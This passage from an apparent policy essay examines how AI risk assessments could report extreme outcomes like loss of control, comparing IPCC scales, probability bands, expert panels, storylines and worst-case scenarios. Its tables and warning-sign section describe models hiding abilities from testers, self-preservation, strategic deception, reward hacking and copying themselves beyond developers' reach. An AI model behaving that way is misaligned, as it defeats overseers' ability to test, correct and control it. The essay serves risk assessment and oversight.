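If existential risk crowded out present harms, the last six changes should be negative. Only one is, a fall of 0.42 points that narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third study was larger and did not reproduce this fall, but it was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked everyone to rate every statement. The fall is therefore still weak evidence of crowding out. In the third study, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

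The experiments show that reading a few headlines does not make people care less about bias or job losses. Participants could rate every danger highly, so the experiments do not test what happens when dangers compete for limited space on a newspaper's front page or limited time in parliament. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading, so the studies cannot show the effects of years of such coverage.

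In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that talk of extinction fails to mobilise the public and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They want to build public pressure for regulation, so their findings may help a campaign choose its slogans, but an assessment has to report a serious danger whether or not it moves people to act.

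Precise numbers can also calm people. Many of Freeman and colleagues' participants guessed that someone with no risk factors had a 5–20% chance of dying if infected. When participants imagined that their own risk was 0.01%, their average worry about activities such as shopping and travelling fell from 4.78 to 4.52 out of seven. Imagining a 20% risk raised it from 4.71 to 5.23. Stating a small probability for an AI catastrophe might similarly reassure readers who had imagined a higher one.

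### From online samples to ministers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public answering online surveys, often for a small payment. Ministers and officials have advisers, more time and more reason to get the answer right, but professional training does not guarantee skill with probabilities. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* (2024), most dentists misjudged the benefit of a treatment that reduced the risk of losing several teeth by a quarter, from a starting risk of 4%. The treatment would spare one patient in 100, but many thought it would spare 25. An official who hears that a safeguard halves a 0.2% risk could overestimate its benefit in the same way.

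Better formats can help professionals too. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review, describes doctors who often miscalculated what a positive test result meant when they were given conditional probabilities, but did far better when the same information was given as counts of patients. The findings on format therefore probably apply to officials, though the effects may be smaller among those comfortable with numbers.

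The results on trust are less certain to carry over to officials. A survey participant judges an unnamed report from one paragraph, while an official may know the institution and remember its last mistake, have met the report's authors, or have political reasons to welcome or resist a finding. The crowding-out result transfers least well, because ministers must divide limited money and staff between dangers. Whether a chapter on loss of control takes resources from work on fraud depends on budgets and agendas, which researchers could study directly.

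## Ways an AI assessment could report extreme outcomes

Authors have to decide whether to mention an improbable outcome before they choose words or numbers to describe it. Space spent on remote dangers leaves less for present ones, and no report can cover every imaginable disaster.

### Which outcomes to include

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they check many healthy people for heart attacks to avoid missing one.

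Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. The company's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the agency's engineers thought the risk was about one in 100.

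AI that could cause human extinction would put eight billion lives at stake, so Price looks for a much stricter standard. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from such AI.

The usual objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

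This works for AI catastrophe in general, but not for choosing between particular scenarios, because most of them have no published probability. The aviation standard also makes the objection harder to answer. In Ord and colleagues' example, even when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, the overall chance is still about one in a million because the argument might be flawed. That is ten times Price's limit, so hardly any argument could show that an imagined disaster is improbable enough to leave out.

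Assessors therefore need an entry test that does not depend on a probability. They could include an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The harm would exceed a stated size, such as one million deaths.
- Somebody has described a causal path from present conditions to that harm.
- Each step on the path has some evidence behind it, from observation, experiments or well-supported theory.

Loss of control over AI meets all the conditions. An AI system that discovers new laws of physics and uses them to destroy the planet fails the third condition, because nothing suggests that such laws exist. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice fails the first, because the harm is too small. The UK Cabinet Office already applies a size test to the National Risk Register, its public list of risks, which includes only those with a substantial national impact.

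For the third condition, assessors could borrow a method from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of its authors separately judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

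A study that failed on any of these points counted as "speculative". One that mostly called for caution made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what it had found. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property:

| Grade | Properties |
|---|---|
| Weakly plausible | Agency, goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from correct examples), persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a loophole), self-preservation, strategic deception |
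| Speculative | Autonomous replication |
| Weakly implausible | Situational awareness (using information about itself, such as that it is being tested) |

They grade loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". The grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence. It is not a probability, though many readers will surely take it for one.

An entry test should require some evidence at each step, but not strong evidence. None of the 19 studies got the top mark for whether its findings hold outside the laboratory, and Uuk and colleagues point out that showing this may be impossible under responsible research practices for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should release a model to find out whether it can escape. Requiring strong evidence would therefore exclude some dangers because they are too serious to test.

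The grades also depend on how strictly reviewers judge the studies. Reviewers graded situational awareness as weakly implausible because the best-designed study counted against it and the others could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in tests. An assessment should not omit an outcome just because one group of reviewers judged one step strictly.

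These conditions would still leave out a danger whose mechanism nobody has thought of. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole through measurements, without having predicted it. An assessment can briefly state this limitation but can't do much more about it.

### Defining the event

To improve on the Safety Report's finding that loss of control has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", an assessment team first has to define what counts as loss of control. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that even a 40% chance of rain is ambiguous until the forecaster defines the event. One listener may take it to mean a 40% chance of rain at some point in the day, and another may think it will rain for 40% of the day.

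Loss of control is far more ambiguous. Uuk and colleagues describe a 2025 review by Charlotte Stix and others that separates three degrees. "Deviation" does little harm and is easy to stop, "bounded" loss of control does severe harm but people can end it, and "strict" loss of control does severe harm and is hard to end. AI agents already deviate from their instructions, so the chance of deviation is close to 100%. A probability for "loss of control" is meaningless unless the assessment specifies the degree.

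The rewritten findings below all concern one strictly defined event: within ten years, AI systems operate outside anyone's control for at least a year despite efforts to stop them, and more than one million people die as a result. The probabilities and grades are invented to illustrate each format.

### The IPCC's scales as they stand

*AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024), a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, suggests that the field adopt standard terms for probability ranges and calls the IPCC's terms a reasonable default. Bommasani's proposal for building consensus on AI policy also draws on the IPCC's calibrated terms and its practice of recording dissent.

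The IPCC's terms would do little for loss of control. An author team could fairly call the evidence medium, since there are many laboratory studies but hardly any from real use. Agreement is low. A strict application of the 2010 rules would produce something like this:

> AI systems will escape human control within ten years and cause more than one million deaths (medium evidence, low agreement, low confidence).

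Under the rules, the authors cannot give a likelihood here. If they rated the evidence as limited, they would have to drop "low confidence" too.

A minister could easily read this as a finding that loss of control probably won't happen. But the same rules would give the opposite statement the same grade:

> AI systems will remain under human control for the next ten years (medium evidence, low agreement, low confidence).

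An assessment that uses confidence grades for extreme outcomes should state both how confident it is that an outcome will happen and how confident it is that the outcome won't happen. When too little is known, confidence in both is low. Reporting only low confidence that the outcome will happen sounds like reassurance, while reporting only low confidence that it won't sounds like a warning.

Changing "will" to "could" doesn't solve the problem. Almost every expert would accept that AI systems could escape control, so an assessment might assign that finding high confidence, but the minister would learn almost nothing from it.

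Neither statement might reach the minister anyway, since IPCC summaries rarely include low-confidence findings.

The scales work better for the parts of the finding that authors can judge. A team might have high confidence that current tests cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities, and medium confidence that agents will be able to work unsupervised for a month by 2030. A government would learn more from those two findings than from one vague rating of the whole catastrophe.

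### The same scales with terms below 1%

Some official scales divide chances below 1% into more than one band. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the five likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The bands don't overlap, and the upper limit of each of the three middle bands is about five times its lower limit.

An AI assessment could add bands of 0.1–1%, 0.01–0.1% and below 0.01%. Wisakanto and colleagues' method for assessing AI risk already uses bands about this wide. Authors would place an outcome in one band, and readers would learn its order of magnitude:

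> The chance that AI systems escape human control within ten years and cause more than one million deaths is between 0.1% and 1%.

The probability band is enough for a government that would buy a safeguard at any chance above 0.1%. An assessment should give the band in numbers, since readers already misunderstand "very unlikely" and would probably understand a stronger phrase no better.

Astronomers could agree on a probability band for an asteroid strike, but AI experts whose estimates run from 0.12% to 20% could not agree on one unless one side changed its estimate. The extra bands would be most useful for recording each expert's own estimate, and for outcomes that nearly everyone considers very improbable.

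The British register also shows why an assessment should use the same period for every danger. It gives the chance of a malicious attack over two years and of other events over five years, because malicious threats change faster. An attack with a 0.2% chance in two years therefore gets the same score as an accident with a 0.2% chance in five years, although the attack is two and a half times as likely in a given year.

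### Ranges with a grade for knowledge

Researchers who study how to analyse and communicate risk often prefer a range of probabilities to a single figure. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains such a range as a statement about the assessor's own beliefs. An assessor who gives an event a 25–50% chance considers it at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as getting heads on a single toss.

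They recommend adding a grade for the strength of the knowledge behind the range. Criteria that Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed in 2009 cover four things:

| | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Major simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broad agreement | Little agreement |
| The process | Well understood, with models that predict well | Poorly understood, with poor models or none |

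Knowledge is strong only if it meets every condition in the first column, weak if any condition in the second applies, and moderate otherwise. In this format the finding might become:

> The chance that AI systems escape human control within ten years and cause more than one million deaths is 0.1–20%. Knowledge of this risk is weak because experts disagree and nobody has been able to check a model of the process against real cases.

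The grade resembles the IPCC's confidence level, but authors always publish a probability range, even when the grade is poor. The grade indicates how much readers should rely on that range. Readers of this finding learn that the chance could be far above 1%, which the strict IPCC version leaves out.

Medicine has long distinguished an estimate from the quality of the evidence for it. A commentary on the website Understanding Uncertainty, written in response to the 2010 review of the IPCC, gives the example that a large but poorly conducted database analysis can produce a precise estimate that deserves little trust.

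A team still has to decide how to combine its members' ranges. Suppose three authors give 0.1–1%, 0.5–5% and 2–20%. The first and last ranges do not overlap, so no single probability falls within all three. The team can publish either 0.1–20%, which covers every view but is wider than anyone's own range, or the three ranges separately.

The grade would soon stop being informative, because almost every extreme outcome would be "weak" on at least one of the four criteria. Authors should therefore always name the criteria that failed, since a government can pay for better data but not for agreement. Readers could also take "weak" as a comment on the danger or on the authors. Wilson and colleagues stress that a careful assessment based on weak knowledge can still be better than a careless one with more data.

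They study AI tools for hiring and found that 75% of published results included no estimate of variability. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" to standardise reporting but have not yet tested whether it helps readers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes a similar proposal for the documents in which developers argue that a system is safe. It recommends a diagram showing the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical level of confidence. A diagram like this would suit a specialist at a regulator better than a minister who has only a few minutes to read it.

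### Probabilities with conditions

Much of the dispute about loss of control concerns how capable AI will become and how well safeguards will work. Authors can set those questions aside by giving the probability for each case:

| | With today's safeguards | If independent testers can reliably catch models that hide what they are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot complete month-long projects unaided | 0.1% | 0.01% |
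| Agents can complete month-long projects unaided | 5% | 1% |

A government can then combine these estimates with its own view of AI progress. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that agents will reach this level and expects safeguards not to improve, the overall chance is about 1.1% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.1%). If it thinks the chance of reaching this level is 80%, the overall chance is about 4%. It can also see that better testing would cut the risk by a factor of five in the more dangerous case.

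These findings would go out of date more slowly than statements about current systems. An official who learns that agents have started to complete month-long projects can read the next row down.

Researchers have already collected some estimates of this kind. In METR's pilot, experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about the pace of progress when asked to suppose that AI had passed a certain milestone. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged that several AI risks would still have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after pragmatic measures to reduce them. The format also matches the "if-then" commitments that Holden Karnofsky and others have proposed, in which a company agrees in advance what it will do if a model shows a dangerous capability.

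Journalists and campaigners may drop the conditions. The table could easily lead to a headline about a 5% chance of catastrophe, or one about 0.01%. Authors can't prevent this, but they can make it harder by putting the condition first ("If agents can complete month-long projects...") and by publishing an overall figure or range beside the table, so that anyone looking for a single number has a better one to quote.

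If a minister wants to know how requiring strict safeguards would change the chance of disaster, the assessment needs to ask experts what would happen if the government required them. If it instead asks how likely disaster is in a world where companies have strict safeguards, the answers may wrongly suggest that safeguards increase the risk. Companies might adopt strict safeguards mainly after something has frightened them, so the chance of disaster in that world could be higher than average even if safeguards always help. Similarly, fires that draw ten fire engines do more damage than fires that draw one, although fire engines reduce damage.

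### The full spread of estimates

Instead of combining experts' estimates, an assessment could publish all of them with the reasons behind them. The Safety Report gives reasons but not the number of experts who hold each view. With 20 invented experts, the finding might look like this:

| Chance of the event within ten years | Experts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 4 | AI systems will not develop the necessary abilities in that time |
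| 0.1–1% | 6 | Monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour early enough |
| 1–10% | 6 | Training may produce harmful goals, but companies will limit what AI systems can access |
| Above 10% | 4 | Competition will push companies to give AI systems access before they understand them |

An official learns that half of these experts put the chance above 1%, and that the most worried group disagrees with the next most worried mainly about how companies will behave. None of the formats discussed so far would provide this information. The government may know more than the experts about company behavior, and can influence it.

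The result depends heavily on who is on the panel. Suppose 80% of AI safety researchers and 20% of professional forecasters would put the chance above 1%. On a panel of 15 safety researchers and five forecasters, we would expect 65% of members to put it above 1%. With five safety researchers and 15 forecasters, we would expect 35%. Because neither figure represents the view of experts in general, organisers should publish their rule for choosing members before they ask any questions, and report each group's answers separately.

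*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that experts' backgrounds matter more when they assess biological weapons than when they assess cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, experts can consult decades of records on software flaws and break-ins. Sophisticated modern attacks with biological weapons have a base rate of practically zero, so experts must reason about events that have never happened. A panel needs people who can judge what a test score means in a real laboratory, biological weapons specialists who can tell a realistic plot from an implausible one, and biodefence practitioners who know which barriers would hold. It also needs training in giving probabilities and a structured way to bring out disagreement. Loss of control has no base rate either, so all of this should apply there too.

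The organisation SaferAI has a method for turning such estimates into an overall risk, which combines a Delphi study, language models that simulate experts, and Monte Carlo simulation. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of results. This preserves the experts' uncertainty, which a single average would hide. The simulated experts are harder to defend in an assessment of AI, and authors should at least show the results without them.

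### Storylines with warning signs

Climate assessments use storylines when they can't give a probability. An AI assessment could do the same and attach an observable sign to each step. The right-hand column of this table comes from the Safety Report, whose evidence ends in late 2025:

| Step towards loss of control | Warning sign | Evidence in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue long plans without help | They reliably finish month-long projects | They lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to obstacles |
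| Models hide their abilities from testers | They score lower when high scores would bring restrictions | This had happened in some experiments |
| A model copies itself beyond its developer's reach | It can rent servers and pass identity checks | It could do many of the tasks for obtaining computing power but not reliably pass identity checks |
| People give such a model power over critical systems | Agents get broad permissions in power grids, finance or cloud computing | Competition put companies under pressure to weaken limits on access |

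A government could learn from the table what to monitor and where it could intervene. For example, stricter identity checks at cloud companies would be an inexpensive way to make the third step harder. The table would also be easy to update between reports.

However, some warning signs might never be visible. A model that hid its abilities well enough would produce no suspicious test scores, and Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace their cause or recover from them. A government that waits for the final sign could act too late.

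*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes combining scenarios with insurers' methods. In a common insurance model, harmful events occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss drawn from a probability distribution. If one kind of AI disaster happened once every 500 years on average and killed two million people each time, the expected loss would be 4,000 deaths a year (2,000,000 ÷ 500), and the chance of at least one such disaster in ten years would be about 2% (1 − e^(−10/500)).

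The model requires insurers to specify how losses would be distributed if the event happened, so someone has to write the storyline describing the event first. The simplest version of the model also assumes that the danger is the same every year. That is reasonable for hailstorms, but both AI systems and the defences change within months, so the yearly rate would need frequent revision.

### The reasonable worst case

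British officials plan for most national emergencies with a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines this as the worst plausible form of a risk after officials discount highly unlikely variations. A government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires the scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and to be based on evidence such as intelligence reports, data or historical precedent. Using such a scenario for every risk prevents officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

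The 2026 register's scenario for a pandemic assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms, and gives this a 5–25% chance within five years. A hospital can work out from it how many staff might be absent. For loss of control, a scenario might read:

> An AI agent copies itself across several cloud companies and disrupts their services. Engineers need three months to remove it. Hospitals and payment systems work only intermittently for two weeks. The chance of this within five years is 0.2–1%.

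This is the easiest of the rewritten findings to use, because a bank, for example, could already test its backup systems against it. But it describes a different event from the others, since the engineers regain control and far fewer than one million people are likely to die. A reasonable worst case deliberately leaves out the most extreme variations, which are what people mean by loss of control in the strict sense. The term "worst case" could therefore falsely reassure readers unless the assessment also describes those more extreme outcomes.

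Plans can also fit one scenario too closely. The UK government notes that a real pandemic could infect more or fewer people than the one in its scenario. It encourages preparation for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services.

The register gives no example to follow for AI itself. The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The register covers AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for gradual changes such as job losses, but a sudden loss of control over AI would be an acute emergency and deserves its own scenario.

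### False precision and political misuse

Some people will object to any of these numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's complaint that studies of how likely catastrophic capabilities are to emerge and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". The developer points out that research on biological weapons often ignores the steps after finding information and doesn't systematically compare AI with an internet search.

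These objections, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, count more against a single figure than against a wide range. Authors can limit false precision by rounding to an order of magnitude and by giving numbers only for events that somebody could later confirm or rule out. The commentary on Understanding Uncertainty recommends that the IPCC give numbers only for such events. Under that rule, an AI assessment could give a probability for "AI systems kill more than one million people within ten years" but not for "AI undermines human control".

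Political misuse is harder to prevent because it can work in either direction. A government can quote 20% to justify regulation or 0.1% to justify doing without it. Leaving out the numbers would not stop this, since politicians can quote "some experts consider such scenarios implausible" just as selectively. Formal grades can be misused too. According to *Uncertainty*, delegates have cynically used the IPCC's calibrated language as a diplomatic tool. The AI reports are safer from this as long as governments do not approve their text.

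Companies have their own reasons to prefer low risk estimates. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can keep some systems out of the high-risk category by judging that they pose no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn that letting companies choose how to assess risk invites "risk hacking", in which they pick whichever method brings the lightest rules.

Companies could make a danger look smaller with truthful figures by choosing what each figure covers. Suppose a danger has a 2% chance over ten years. If the risk is constant, a company can report a 0.017% chance per month (1 − 0.98^(1/120)). If the danger is spread evenly over 20 models, it can report about 0.1% per model over the ten years. An assessment that copied these figures would make the same danger look about 20 or 120 times smaller. To prevent this, the assessors have to specify the event, the period and the set of AI systems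 before they ask any company for an estimate.
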